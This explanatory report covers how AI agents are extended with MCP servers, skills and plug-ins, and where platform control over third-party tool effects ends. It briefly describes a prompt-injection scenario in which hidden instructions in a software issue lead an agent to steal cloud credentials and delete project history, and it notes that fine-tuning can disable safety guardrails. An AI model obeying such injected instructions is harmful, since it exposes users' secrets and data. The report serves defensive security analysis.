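# Governing AI agents that use plug-ins, skills and third-party tools

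## How AI agents are extended, and what their effect surface is

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses the steps towards a goal and a surrounding program carries them out, for example by opening files, sending messages, booking meetings or running code. Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor are agents, and so is OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that within weeks of OpenClaw's release, hundreds of thousands of people were connecting it to their messages, email, calendars and files.

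Most agents also accept extensions written by third parties. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 agent systems, and only one of them, the coding agent Aider, takes no third-party extensions. An extension may be a function that the agent can call, a folder of instructions, or a package of both. Its author may be a large software company or a hobbyist, and after installation it often works with whatever access the user gave the agent. The company that supplies the agent can write rules for the agent but often cannot inspect the extensions, and it still has to judge in advance what the agent will be able to change with them.

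### How a model's text becomes an action

A language model by itself produces only text. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), the launch post for an early extension system, explains that this text can contain useful instructions, but that "another process" has to follow them. That process is the client, the program that runs the agent, loads its extensions and passes on the model's tool calls. The platform is whoever supplies the client and sets its rules.

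The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard by which programs called servers offer tools to agents. The weather example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) shows the cycle in a simple form, as follows.

1. The client asks the server for its tools. The server returns a list in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. One entry has the name `get_weather`, a one-line description and a schema, which sets out the arguments that a call must contain: here a single string, the location.
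2. The client puts the list before the model, together with the user's request.
3. The model emits a structured call, with the name `get_weather` and the argument "New York". Nothing has yet happened outside the model, since the call is itself only text.
4. The client forwards the call to the server, whose own code does the work.
5. The server returns a result (72°F, partly cloudy) and the client adds it to the text that the model reads next. The model then answers the user or emits another call.

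Zhu and colleagues describe the same cycle as thought, action and observation, following the ReAct framework that Yao and colleagues formalised in 2023. Early implementations described the tools to the model in prose and relied on it to format its calls correctly. Typed schemas made the calls machine-readable, so the client could check them.

An agent usually connects to more than one server. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, the client fetches the tools from every connected server and merges them into a single list for the model. Some servers run on the user's machine, as the standard filesystem server does when Claude Desktop launches it. Others run remotely, such as the server for the error-monitoring service Sentry, which runs on Sentry's platform.

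The model chooses tools based on their descriptions, normally without seeing their code. The client sends the call and receives the result, but it does not see what a remote server does in between. In the weather example, the client sends a place name and receives a temperature. Neither message shows whether the server's operator also stored the place name or passed it to an advertiser.

### Tools, servers, skills, plug-ins and registries

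A tool is a function that an agent can call to read or change something outside the model. On 23 March 2023, OpenAI added two of its own tools to ChatGPT, a text-based web browser and a Python interpreter, alongside services from Expedia, Slack and other companies.

At that stage each new data source needed its own custom connection. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024), of 25 November 2024, offered a common one, with ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack and GitHub among others. An MCP server is a program that offers tools over this protocol. The Claude Desktop app was the client in the first working version: Willison (2024), in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, describes how the app runs servers as separate processes and exchanges messages with them. (MCP's own documents call the whole application the host, and keep the word client for the connector that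 the host opens to each server. Here client means the whole application.)

A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when a task seems to need it. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) introduced the format on 16 October 2025, and Anthropic made it an open standard on 18 December. The paper's worked example is a skill for PDF documents. When the agent starts, only the skill's name and description enter the model's context. If the task involves a PDF, the model reads the skill's main file through its shell, a tool that runs typed commands on the computer, and may then read a second file about filling in forms. The folder also contains a Python script for extracting form fields, which the model can run without loading it into its context. Installing such a skill changes what the agent does with its existing tools,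 above all the shell, and need not add any new ones.

The word "plug-in" has changed in meaning. In OpenAI's 2023 system, it meant an outside web service with a manifest, a machine-readable file that gave the service's address and separate descriptions for the user and the model. Today it usually means an installable package that may bundle skills, MCP server settings and code, so a single installation can add several components with quite different powers. Claude Code gained these plug-ins on 9 October 2025, according to Composio's *Improving your coding workflow with Claude Code Plugins*. Anthropic's *Customize Claude Code with plugins* lists what one could contain at launch: typed shortcuts, subordinate agents, MCP servers, and hooks, which alter the client's behaviour at key points in its work. One simple plug-in, `commit-commands`, adds commands for recording code changes, uploading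 them and proposing them to a project, according to Anthropic.

Users find and install all of these extensions through public catalogues called registries or marketplaces. The Model Context Protocol (2025) project launched its MCP Registry in preview on 8 September 2025. The registry stores descriptive data about servers and, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation, uses the internet's domain-name system to verify the names under which publishers list them. This check helps to establish who published a server, but not what the server does. Anybody can open a marketplace for Claude Code plug-ins by putting a correctly formatted file in a code repository or at a web address, so the party that runs a catalogue may have no connection with the platform.

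### The effect surface

An effect is a change outside the agent that a tool call causes, and sending data out counts as one. The effect surface of an agent is the set of all effects that it can reach through permitted sequences of calls, given its credentials and its environment. Let P be the set of permitted sequences, K the credentials and E the environment, and let eff(s, K, E) stand for the effects that a sequence s can cause under those conditions. The effect surface is then the union

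R = ⋃ eff(s, K, E), taken over every s in P.

"Permitted" here covers every sequence of calls that the client, the operating system and the remote services will let through, whether or not anybody wanted it. The definition covers sequences because the result of one call can supply the arguments of the next, so two tools together may have effects that neither has alone. It includes credentials and environment because agents inherit both. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) lists what a cloud-hosted agent may pick up from the machine it runs on: keys and tokens, the right to execute commands, access to internal services, and the ability to alter shared databases. A tool's description does not have to mention any of these.

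The literature has no standard term for an agent's effect surface. Chen and colleagues use "capability surface" for what is at risk in an agent system. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) uses "action space" and finds that general-purpose action tools such as `computer_mouse_click` widen it most. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* uses "ambient authority" for inherited access only. The advantage of "effect surface" is that it refers to outcomes rather than functions, though outcomes are much harder to list.

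The same tool can have mild or serious effects. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades the tools in a simulated office workspace by the harm an attacker could do with them. It grades creating a calendar event at level 2 or level 4, depending on whether the call names an outside participant. To grade a call that reschedules an event, the grader must also look up the event to see who already takes part in it.

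Arguments about extensions easily slide between four sets of effects:

- declared effects (D), which the extension's description or manifest discloses;
- authorised effects (A), to which the user or the deploying organisation has agreed;
- reachable effects (R), which make up the effect surface;
- observed effects (O), which took place and left a record.

Every observed effect was reachable, so O lies inside R. No other inclusion is guaranteed. A description may omit effects or list some that can never happen, and a user may agree to things that the agent cannot do. The agent is under control when every reachable effect is authorised (R ⊆ A). An unauthorised effect in the log proves a failure of control, but the absence of one does not prove that the agent is under control, because logs cover only O and R may include unauthorised effects that nobody has yet triggered.

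*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes three sources of evidence: developers' descriptions; program analysis, which can identify possible operations; and execution records, which show what occurred. These correspond roughly to the sets D, R and O. The paper proposes merging them into "effect contracts" that also mark uncertain effects, since a call may pass data to another service or schedule a later action without the tool's interface showing it.

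Declarations alone can help detect actions an agent takes without confirmation. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), every tool has a declared effect and a record of what it reads and writes, which the model does not see by default. A checking program replays the agent's calls against these declarations, and in one test set it counted 94 deletions and sends that the base model had made without confirmation. The check needs no human labels, but it assumes the declarations are true. That assumption is fair for tools in a research environment but much weaker for tools from a public catalogue.

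Nobody can tell from a program alone which actions are authorised. Zhu and colleagues locate the safety problem of agents in actions that no one has explicitly authorised, but users rarely spell out what they agree to. They ask for a result without specifying how to achieve it.

R ⊆ A is arguably too strict. Chen and colleagues compare an agent to a partially trusted human delegate. They argue for bounded authority and recovery from failures because no static analysis or finite set of tests can rule out unsafe behaviour in open-ended work. Companies accept a similar risk when they employ bookkeepers who could steal. But the comparison is limited, because a bookkeeper has a job to lose and a stranger cannot redirect her by hiding a sentence in an invoice. Even if the condition is unattainable, it is a useful yardstick, since the platform has left whatever lies in R but outside A to the model's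 good behaviour.

### A calendar tool, a file reader and a shell

In a hypothetical example, a user asks an agent on her laptop to find the date of the next review meeting in her project notes, enter it in her calendar, and run the project's tests. The agent has a calendar tool, a file reader limited to the project folder, and a shell. The shell runs under her own account with an open network connection, and her home folder contains a key to her company's cloud service.

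| Effects | Calendar tool | File reader | Shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared | Creates an event | None | Runs a command and returns its output |
| Authorised | One event in her own calendar, without guests | None | Temporary files that the tests write in the project folder |
| Reachable | Any event at any time, with invitations to any address | None on its own | Anything that her account and the keys on the laptop allow |
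| Observed | One event | None; the log shows one file read | One test run, with its output |

The calendar tool can already do somewhat more than it appears to, since an invitation to an outside address can include the text of a project file in its description field. With the shell, the agent can do far more, such as delete the user's documents, upload them to any website, use the cloud key to shut down her company's servers, or schedule a program to run after the conversation has ended. Restricting the file reader to one folder no longer protects her other files, because a shell command can print any file that her account can open. If the client keeps its settings in an ordinary file, the agent can also edit those and add another extension. Removing the calendar tool may change little if the laptop also stores a password for the calendar service. The shell's effects don't appear in the tool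 list, which has grown from two entries to three and accurately describes the shell as a tool that runs a command and returns its output.

In a post on tool descriptions, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project (2026) warns that a single injected instruction can make an agent with an unrestricted shell leak data, whether the shell came through MCP or with the client. An injected instruction is text from outside, such as a line in a web page, that the model treats as a command. Chen and colleagues describe a scenario in which a developer asks an agent to summarise issues, the public problem reports on a software project. One issue contains hidden instructions that lead the agent to read the developer's cloud credentials, send them to an outside address and delete the project's history. These actions appear in the log as a series of legitimate-looking tool calls.

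The bottom row of the table may be incomplete even in the harmless version of the invented case. If the test program downloaded a software package and overwrote an older one, the log would contain the command and the program's printed output, but might well not mention the package.

The same kind of tool can have a small effect surface in a different environment. OpenAI's 2023 code interpreter also ran arbitrary code, but behind a firewall, with temporary disk space and no internet access. OpenAI acknowledged that these restrictions limited what the interpreter could do, but considered them the right initial trade-off.

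### The usual parts of a governance layer

Platforms and organisations try to narrow the gap between reachable and authorised effects with a handful of measures, which together form a governance layer.

- Registry review: the operator of a catalogue examines an extension before listing it.
- Allow list: the client accepts only extensions that the organisation has approved. GitHub Copilot, for instance, can limit developers to the servers in a chosen registry, as *Model Context Protocol Registry* notes.
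- Approval prompt: the client shows the user a proposed call and waits for consent. The Model Context Protocol (2024) specification has said since its first revision that there "should" be a human in the loop, and the text of July 2026 still says "should" rather than "must".
- Sandbox: an isolated environment restricts the files, networks and credentials that a tool's code can touch.
- Log: the client or server records calls and results for later inspection.

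A common package format for plug-ins has existed since August 2026, but it deliberately leaves permissions, approval and sandboxing for each client to decide, as Kirschner (2026) explains in *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins*.

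## Where a platform's control ends when an agent calls a third-party tool

Allow lists, approval prompts and argument checks act before a call leaves the client, and the third party's code runs afterwards. Following one call from start to finish helps show what the platform still controls once that code is running.

### One invoice from request to result

In another hypothetical example, a consultant asks her agent to bill a customer, Marlow Ltd, £1,200 for work done in July. She has installed an invoicing server from a small software firm that runs it on its own machines. The server offers one tool, `create_invoice(customer, amount)`, and relies on an accounting service, an email provider and a card processor. She has agreed to one new invoice in her accounts and one email to Marlow.

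| Step | Who controls it | What the platform can see | What the platform can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The user makes her request | The user | The full text | The whole task |
| 2. The client puts the tool list before the model | The platform chooses the tools; the firm writes the description | Name, description and schema | It can leave the tool out |
| 3. The model emits `create_invoice("Marlow Ltd", 1200)` | The model, as its supplier trained it | The call | The call |
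| 4. The client checks the call and forwards it | The platform | Name, arguments and the conversation so far | The call, for the last time |
| 5. The server runs its code | The firm | Nothing | It can close the connection, but the work may continue |
| 6. The accounting, email and card services act | Each service, within the rights of the credentials that the server presents | Nothing | Nothing, unless it issued those credentials |
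| 7. The server returns "Invoice 1043 created" | The firm | The text of the result | It can keep the result from the model, but the invoice exists |

At step 4 the client can refuse any amount above £5,000, reject a customer who is not in the address book, or ask the consultant to confirm. From step 5 onwards, as with the weather server, the platform can rely only on what the firm reports. The server may have emailed the invoice, charged a card that Marlow left on file, or put Marlow on monthly billing, and "Invoice 1043 created" would be true in each case. Even an honest firm could have changed what the server does, for example by adding automatic payment reminders last week because its other customers wanted them.

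Better records of a tool call do not show the platform what happens on the third party's server. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) catalogues twenty mechanisms for governing AI systems while they run, including the cryptographic signing of tool calls. A signature lets a verifier confirm which model issued a call, which tool it named, which arguments it passed and that nobody altered them. Anthropic and Google have versions in production, but these let the provider check its own signatures and do not yet give outsiders independent proof. A signed invoice call would prove that the model asked for £1,200 from Marlow Ltd, but not what the server did to Marlow's card.

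### Why a rule about calls does not settle effects

The invoice is an instance of a general argument about open tool systems:

1. A platform's rule about tool calls refers to what the client has in hand before it forwards a call: the tool's name, its arguments and the conversation so far.
2. The effects of the call also depend on the server's code and on the state of the services behind it.
3. A third party chooses that code, can change it, and need not show it to the platform.
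4. Two servers can therefore accept the same call and return the same result, although one causes only authorised effects and the other adds an unauthorised one.
5. The rule gives the same verdict on both. If it lets the first server's call through, it lets the second's through as well.

An agent can therefore follow the rule exactly and still cause an unauthorised effect. The rule is a function g(n, x, h) of the tool's name n, the call's arguments x and the history h, and it returns "allow" or "refuse". The call's effects are eff(n, x, c, w), where c is the server's code and w is the state of the services behind it. Since g does not depend on c, no refinement of g can distinguish between the two servers. A lower limit on the amount would block some calls to both servers, and a ban on the tool would block all calls to both.

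Only the third premise depends on whether the platform is open to third-party tools. When a platform writes its own tools, it chooses the code and can make it fit the rules. With each third-party tool, somebody else chooses the code, so the platform's rules determine less of what the agent can do, even if the rules stay the same and the client checks every call perfectly.

A tool's name can be a poor guide to its effects even when no third party is involved. The Agent Stack's *OpenClaw Architecture*, a practitioner's reading of that project's documentation, notes that OpenClaw's `exec` tool can run a command in a sandbox, on the machine that hosts the agent, or on a paired device. Its browser tool can control an isolated browser or one in which the user is already signed in to her accounts. But the person who runs OpenClaw chose those settings and can look them up, whereas the consultant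 cannot look up the invoicing firm's code.

Unauthorised effects can therefore occur even when a rule works as written. The argument doesn't include an estimate of how often this happens, and most invoicing firms presumably do nothing beyond sending the invoice.

### What the platform still controls

A defender of the platform can accept all five premises and still argue that rules about calls are only part of its power. The platform also decides which extensions to admit and when to withdraw them, which credentials they receive, and what network connections they can open. It can use these powers without reading the server's code, but in the invoice case some give it much more control than others.

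Admission is the platform's decision, made before any call, about whether to make the firm's server available. It applies to the server as a whole and gives the platform no control over the card charge once the server has been admitted. Its value depends on how much a reviewer can find out beforehand, which a later section covers.

Credentials can extend control further. Suppose the accounting service issues a token that only permits creating invoices for Marlow, and the server has no other way into the consultant's accounts. The accounting service will then refuse to delete a ledger, whatever the firm's code attempts, so the second premise is much weaker for that service. The token doesn't limit what the firm does with the email provider and the card processor if it uses its own accounts there. The firm also still has the customer's name and the amount, which it received in the call itself.

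Network controls work where the platform controls the machine. If the consultant had installed the server on her laptop, the client could have limited its connections to the accounting service's address. With a remote server, the platform can only choose whether to connect.

Revoking a tool's access stops later calls but does not recall an email the tool has already sent. It also happens only after someone notices a problem, which the platform's own log may not show.

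The reply therefore shows that a platform keeps some control after it admits third-party tools, but it does not refute the argument about call rules. An effect can be controlled if it has to pass through something that the platform or the user's organisation governs, such as a narrowly scoped token, a network filter or a process boundary. The invoice example has few such points. Their number depends largely on how the extension system is designed.

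### From ChatGPT plug-ins to skills

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares ChatGPT's plug-ins, MCP servers and skills on nine security-related properties. The table below, based on the paper, covers the four that matter most for the traced call.

| | ChatGPT plug-ins (2023–2024) | MCP servers (from November 2024) | Skills (from October 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the code runs | On the plug-in provider's servers | On the user's machine or on a remote server | Wherever the client runs commands, from a cloud sandbox to the user's own machine |
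| Whether actions are typed | Yes; the manifest lists every operation and its parameters | Yes; each tool has a schema | No; the instructions are free text, and scripts can do anything |
| Who reviews them | OpenAI, by automated and human checks before publication | Nobody is obliged to | Nobody is obliged to, in the major community marketplaces |
| Whose privileges they use | The provider's, on its own servers | The user's, if the server runs locally; otherwise the operator's | The user's, unless the client isolates them |

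Li and colleagues give the old plug-ins the best of their four marks on every property that the specification itself settles, and give skills one of the two worst. They reason that a plug-in's manifest confined it to a declared set of actions that a reviewer could inspect. The manifest did limit which calls an agent could make to the plug-in, but it did not limit what the provider's servers did when called. A 2023 plug-in with a typed `create_invoice` operation could also have charged a card from those servers, and the manifest would not have prevented it. The best mark requires that an attacker could not exploit the property without breaching the mechanism's own contract, but a dishonest provider would breach it.

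The plug-ins limited the damage in other ways. Their code ran remotely, away from the user's files and keys, and OpenAI examined each one first. They were also unpopular. Authors needed programming skill to describe an interface, and typed remote calls could not express a multi-step procedure. OpenAI stopped new plug-in conversations on 19 March 2024 and shut the system down on 9 April.

MCP still uses typed calls, but it no longer requires a review, and it brought third-party code onto users' machines. An invoicing server on the consultant's laptop may run with her own access to the system, which would let it read her tax returns too.

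A skill can have an agent perform an action without providing a tool named for that action. For example, an invoicing skill can tell the agent to run a script instead of offering a `create_invoice` tool. The client then receives a shell command such as `python invoice.py --customer "Marlow Ltd" --amount 1200`. A rule about `create_invoice` doesn't apply to this command, while a rule about the shell has to cover everything a shell can do.

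A skill's author can list the tools the skill may use in an optional field, `allowed-tools`, but the specification does not require clients to act on it. According to Li and colleagues, Claude Code applies the field when it authorises tool use, while Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, does not read it. Whether a skill runs with the user's privileges also depends on the client. The same skill runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's Claude API but with the user's full local privileges under Claude Code, which has since added optional file and network isolation.

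Li and colleagues also point out that a skill never has to state what it needs, so neither the user nor an auditing tool can tell whether a client's sandbox is restrictive enough. This weakens the defender's reply that the client can confine the skill to a sandbox.

### OpenClaw's plug-ins

Unlike ChatGPT with its plug-ins, OpenClaw runs third-party code inside its own main process. *Plugin internals*, the project's documentation, describes four stages.

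1. OpenClaw finds candidate plug-ins and reads their manifests.
2. Its core decides whether each plug-in is enabled, disabled or blocked. It can validate the settings from the manifest without running any plug-in code.
3. It loads the code of an enabled native plug-in (one written for OpenClaw) into the Gateway, its central process. The code then registers whatever it provides, such as tools, network handlers, background services and hooks.
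4. The rest of OpenClaw reads the resulting list and makes the tools available.

The manifest helps OpenClaw find plug-ins, check their settings and explain errors, but from the third stage on it does not confine them. Native plug-ins have no sandbox, and OpenClaw gives them "the same process-level trust boundary as core code". It warns that a malicious one amounts to arbitrary code execution inside the OpenClaw process. GitLab's *GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf* (2026), a security notice of 3 March, likewise records that plug-ins' ability to run system commands lies within the trusted boundary.

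OpenClaw's core fully controls the names of messaging actions, but plug-ins control what those actions do. The core keeps one shared `message` tool for all chat services, with a closed list of action names such as `send`. A plug-in cannot add a name while it runs; its author has to propose a change to the core. But the plug-in for each chat service carries out the action, so its code determines what `send` does.

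One of the core's own checks also depends on the plug-in. An argument to the messaging tool may contain a path to a local file, and the core adjusts such paths to fit the sandbox. The core uses a list supplied by the plug-in to identify which of the plug-in's special arguments hold paths. If the plug-in's author leaves one out, by mistake or on purpose, the list won't identify that argument as needing the check.

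Some plug-in activity involves no tool call. The Agent Stack notes that a plug-in can register a web address or an automatic reply that works without invoking the agent. Rules about the agent's calls don't apply to this activity.

This design removes two of the defender's four powers. OpenClaw cannot limit which secrets or network connections a plug-in inside the Gateway can use, because the plug-in shares the Gateway process's network connections and the secrets in its memory. The defender keeps admission and revocation, but each has a documented limit. The allow list, `plugins.allow`, permits plug-ins by identifier and does not verify where their code came from. When OpenClaw retires a plug-in, the plug-in has five seconds to shut down cleanly, after which OpenClaw refuses late results. Even then, calls still running can continue, and OpenClaw does not automatically close resources the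 plug-in created.

OpenClaw discloses this and advises users to keep allow lists and choose their sources with care. It also accepts packages in other formats, but it treats them as content, mostly skills, and does not import their code. The Agent Stack calls running code in the same process an explicit trade-off, which seems fair because such code can extend almost any part of the program.

Other projects have made different choices. In the gateway program clawpatrol, a plug-in has to declare which outside addresses it contacts, and clawpatrol trusts ordinary network declarations on first use. It blocks a plug-in that needs full access to the machine until the operator approves it, and an upgrade requires new approval. open-agent-tools-coder's *oats plugins* documents a manifest that is "purely descriptive". The program uses it for display and filtering and does not compare it with what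 the plug-in's code does. All three projects have a manifest, but a user can infer very little from its presence about whether anything makes the plug-in comply with it.

### How common outside enforcement is

*Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Hu, 2026) examined 70 publicly available agent projects, with the list fixed on 23 March 2026. AI agents helped search the code, and human researchers made the final judgements. In an audit of 15 projects, the first and second codings agreed on 94% of the fields.

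Most commonly, projects add tools through an explicit internal list, as 24 do. Hu calls this list a registry, but it is inside the program and is not a public catalogue. Ten projects build on MCP first, and seven have a full plug-in system with versions and dynamic loading. Eight define tools directly in the source code. The other 21 use configuration files, markers on functions, centrally managed tool systems or outside services.

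Hu's survey classifies each of the 70 projects by the main way it organises tools, so the count of 17 probably understates how many are open to strangers' tools. OpenClaw, for example, has a large plug-in system but appears under "enterprise".

Seventeen per cent of the projects run tools directly on the host with no isolation, and 45% use a separate process, which usually still runs under the user's account with access to the user's files. Another 31% use containers, which give a program its own restricted view of files and network, and 7% use finer-grained WebAssembly sandboxes. So 62% of the projects lack the kind of boundary a platform could use to confine a tool whose code it does not trust. Forty per cent keep no record of security events, which makes it harder to know when to revoke anything.

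Hu also reports that every project with containers has a policy engine, a component that checks actions against written rules, compared with 23% of the rest. This would suggest that the stronger controls tend to occur together, but the accompanying statistics are inconsistent. Hu defines "support" as the share of all projects that have both features and puts it at 0.89, but it can't exceed 0.31 because only 31% of projects use containers. The pattern is plausible, but the paper does not establish how strong it is.

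A rule also needs something to enforce it before the call goes out. The consultant could write "never invoice more than £5,000" in the agent's instructions, or the client could check the amount and refuse to send the call if it is over £5,000. The Agent Stack describes the same division in OpenClaw, where instructions in the prompt are advisory, while tool policies, approvals and sandboxes enforce limits. If a user puts a tool on the deny list, OpenClaw does not send the tool's description to the model.

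Ansari assesses this difference across the services of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms, including action permissions, tool sandboxes and the power to suspend a deployment, rely on technology already in commercial use. That rating means only that the technology is available, and of the four companies, only OpenAI supplies its own tool sandbox. The others mainly give customers guidance on building one.

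Ansari also considers how each mechanism would hold up against different adversaries. One is a fine-tuner, who retrains the model's weights. Qi and colleagues had earlier found that such retraining can disable a model's safety guardrails. Ansari rates permissions, sandboxing and suspension as partly adequate against a fine-tuner with moderate resources and inadequate against one with large resources. These ratings assume that enforcement runs through the model. Policy engines and gateways outside it "may retain higher resilience", which makes sense because retraining a model does not change the client's comparison with 5,000. The ratings are one author's judgements, not test results. A second rater checked seven of the twenty readiness ratings and agreed exactly on five.

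Enforcing a rule outside the model controls which calls the agent makes, but not what a third-party tool does after it receives one. Ansari's ratings are of little help in assessing what happens after the call because the four adversaries are the model's developer, the company that deploys it, the user and the fine-tuner, not the operator of a third-party tool. Access control and suspension, as Ansari defines them, apply to the model provider's customers. The provider could therefore cut off the consultant, but the invoicing firm's server would continue whatever it had already started.

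## What a tool's description reveals about its effects

Before an agent first calls a third-party tool, it has little information about the tool beyond the name, schema and description that the tool's author supplied. In *How are AI agents used?* (March 2026), Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute used such information to find out what agents can do. Stein gathered 177,436 tools that developers had published on MCP servers since November 2024 and classified them by what their authors had written about them.

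### Sorting tools by their descriptions

Stein classified each tool by its direct impact and its generality. A perception tool reads data, a reasoning tool analyses it, and an action tool changes something outside the agent. A narrow tool works in a constrained environment, such as one company's service, while a general tool works in an open one, such as the web. Searching Ticketmaster for tickets is narrow perception, and sending cryptocurrency through Coinbase is narrow action. Operating a computer through mouse clicks is general action.

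A search of GitHub and Smithery, a large registry, found 73,338 possible servers. Stein removed duplicates and servers that no GitHub user had starred. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, then discarded entries that were not MCP servers, leaving 19,388, and extracted the tools from each server's README, the introductory text that accompanies published code. It then assigned the classes. Human specialists who labelled samples agreed with the model on direct impact in 81% of cases and on generality in 72%. Agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.7 for impact but only 0.3 for generality, so the figures on general tools are less reliable.

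The classes are based on each tool's README rather than its code, so a tool that writes to the disk counts as a perception tool if the README mentions only reading.

To estimate use, Stein collected monthly downloads for 3,854 of the servers from NPM and PyPI, the standard public libraries of JavaScript and Python packages. Action tools make up 36% of published tools, but their share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. For servers from registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%. General tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of the downloads of general-purpose servers involved tools that can act.

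Download counts do not measure how often agents call a tool, however. One developer may download the same server for every new virtual machine, while another installs it once and lets an agent call it thousands of times. Remote servers need no download, so they are missing from the data. Stein also counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server, so a person who installs a file server only to read documents adds to the figure for its delete tool. If server authors began to put more tools that write data on each server, the share of action tools would rise even if agents wrote no more than before. Stein therefore treats the data as a sign of what developers try out, not as a measure of routine work.

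The method has already been used in a trial monitoring project between the AI Security Institute and UK financial authorities, including the Bank of England. Stein counted the servers with tools that can execute payments and found 47 in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026, with a trend towards cryptocurrencies, whose transfers are harder to reverse. Descriptions suit this purpose well because a regulator wants an early sign of where to direct its questions, and developers of payment tools have good reason to advertise that their tools make payments, but they have less reason to mention that a tool also keeps a copy of each transaction.

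### Why a browser or shell resists description

Stein acknowledges that the method cannot classify what agents do with general tools. A tool that transfers cryptocurrency has clear risks, but a browser tool can download a file the user needs or a piece of malware.

A tool's effects are hard to describe when they depend little on the tool itself. Every call to a cryptocurrency tool moves an amount from a wallet to an address, so one sentence can describe them all. By contrast, a mouse-click tool takes a horizontal and a vertical position, which allows about two million calls on a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, and the effect of each depends on what the screen shows at the time. The same click can close a window, buy a plane ticket or accept a contract. In the notation eff(n, x, c, w), only w, the state of the services, differs between these cases. No description can list all these outcomes,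 if only because people will build new websites after it is written.

A shell tool takes a program of any length as its argument, so a complete list of its effects would have to cover every program that the machine can run.

A shell tool's description can be short and true, such as "This tool can do anything that the user's account can do." That sentence gives a correct upper limit on the shell's effects, but it does not help a client distinguish running the tests from deleting the project. Adding examples makes the description more informative, but only about the uses they cover.

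Stein suggests that monitors could look at skills instead, since an agent with a general tool still needs instructions for a particular job. A written procedure for filing tax returns reveals more about the intended use than the browser the agent uses to file them. But monitors would then face the same problem with another text written by a third party.

### MCP's read-only and destructive hints

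Since March 2025, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has let server developers annotate their tools in a standard form. Four of these annotations describe a tool's behaviour, each with a yes-or-no value.

| Annotation | What it states | Value if the author omits it | What a client might do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | No | Skip the confirmation if the answer is yes |
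| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something rather than only add to it | Yes | Warn the user before the call |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | No | Retry after a failure if the answer is yes |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside parties | Yes | Examine the result for untrusted content |

The server's author writes these values, and the protocol doesn't check them against the code, so a tool marked as read-only could still delete files. The current Model Context Protocol specification, dated 28 July 2026, therefore says that clients "must" treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from trusted servers. The previous version (Model Context Protocol, 2025) took the same position and classed tools as arbitrary code execution. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, written for users of the project's C# kit, adds that clients should "never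 make tool use decisions" based on annotations from untrusted servers.

Each client decides which servers to trust. According to the Model Context Protocol project, most clients trust a server once the user has installed it. With such a client, the consultant who installed the invoicing server has already vouched for its annotations, probably without seeing them.

While the annotations were still a proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag that it cannot trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. The project settled on calling every annotation a hint and letting the client decide how much weight to give it.

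The cautious defaults are part of an answer. If a tool's author says nothing, the client should assume that the tool can destroy data and reach outside parties. A dishonest author can gain only by making the tool look safer than that, so a client could believe a "destructive" label from an unknown author and still disregard a "read-only" one. This would help with careful authors but not malicious ones, who are unlikely to label their tools destructive. It also depends on clients following the defaults, which they do to varying degrees, and many servers have no annotations.

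Even honest annotations have only four yes-or-no values, which cannot show whether a tool involves money or personal data, or who the recipient is. The consultant's `create_invoice` is clearly not read-only and deals with outside parties. It is debatable whether charging Marlow's card would make it destructive, since the charge only adds an entry to a ledger but money still leaves an account.

Several proposals would add new annotations, including ones for trust and sensitivity that GitHub and OpenAI drafted jointly. Model Context Protocol's interest group on the subject counts six proposals, and its agenda includes annotations that a server supplies at run time. These could describe each call more precisely, but the same author would still supply them. The project advises relying on network controls or a sandbox for any guarantee.

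### When the description and the code disagree

Even a trusted author can write an inaccurate description. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared tool descriptions with source code on a large scale in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*. Their first example is a weather tool whose description mentions only a query. Its code also stores the city in a local history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. The developer may have meant this to improve later recommendations.

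Shi and colleagues separate what a tool is for, its functionality Φ, from what running it does to its surroundings, its environmental effects Ψ. Each has a claimed version, which the description conveys, and an actual one, which the code produces. A tool T is inconsistent under this condition:

DCI(T) = (Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) or (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim)

A tool is thus inconsistent if its claimed and actual functions differ, or if it has an effect that its description doesn't claim. The set Ψ_claim corresponds to the declared effects D for a single tool. The formula is stricter about functions than about effects, because claiming a function that the code lacks makes a tool inconsistent, while claiming an effect that never happens does not. A description that listed every conceivable effect would therefore meet the condition on effects without telling the user which effects the tool actually has.

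The formula does not include authorised effects. A tool that deletes all the user's files is consistent if its description says so. A tool that offers to search cloud storage but searches only the local disk is inconsistent, although the worst result may be a failed search. The measure assesses whether descriptions are reliable, so the number of inconsistent tools does not show how many tools are dangerous.

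The paper divides inconsistencies into seven subtypes and illustrates each with a tool for finding files. The tool's description is "Search local files by name" unless the table gives a different one.

| Subtype | Relation between description and code | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared functionality | The code does more than the description covers | It also searches cloud storage |
| Overclaimed functionality | The code does less | The description includes cloud storage, but the code searches only the local disk |
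| Misclaimed functionality | The code does something else | It deletes the named file |
| Ambiguous functionality | The description is too vague to fix a function | "Process local files" |
| Resource overconsumption | An undeclared effect uses resources above some threshold | It first builds an index of the whole disk |
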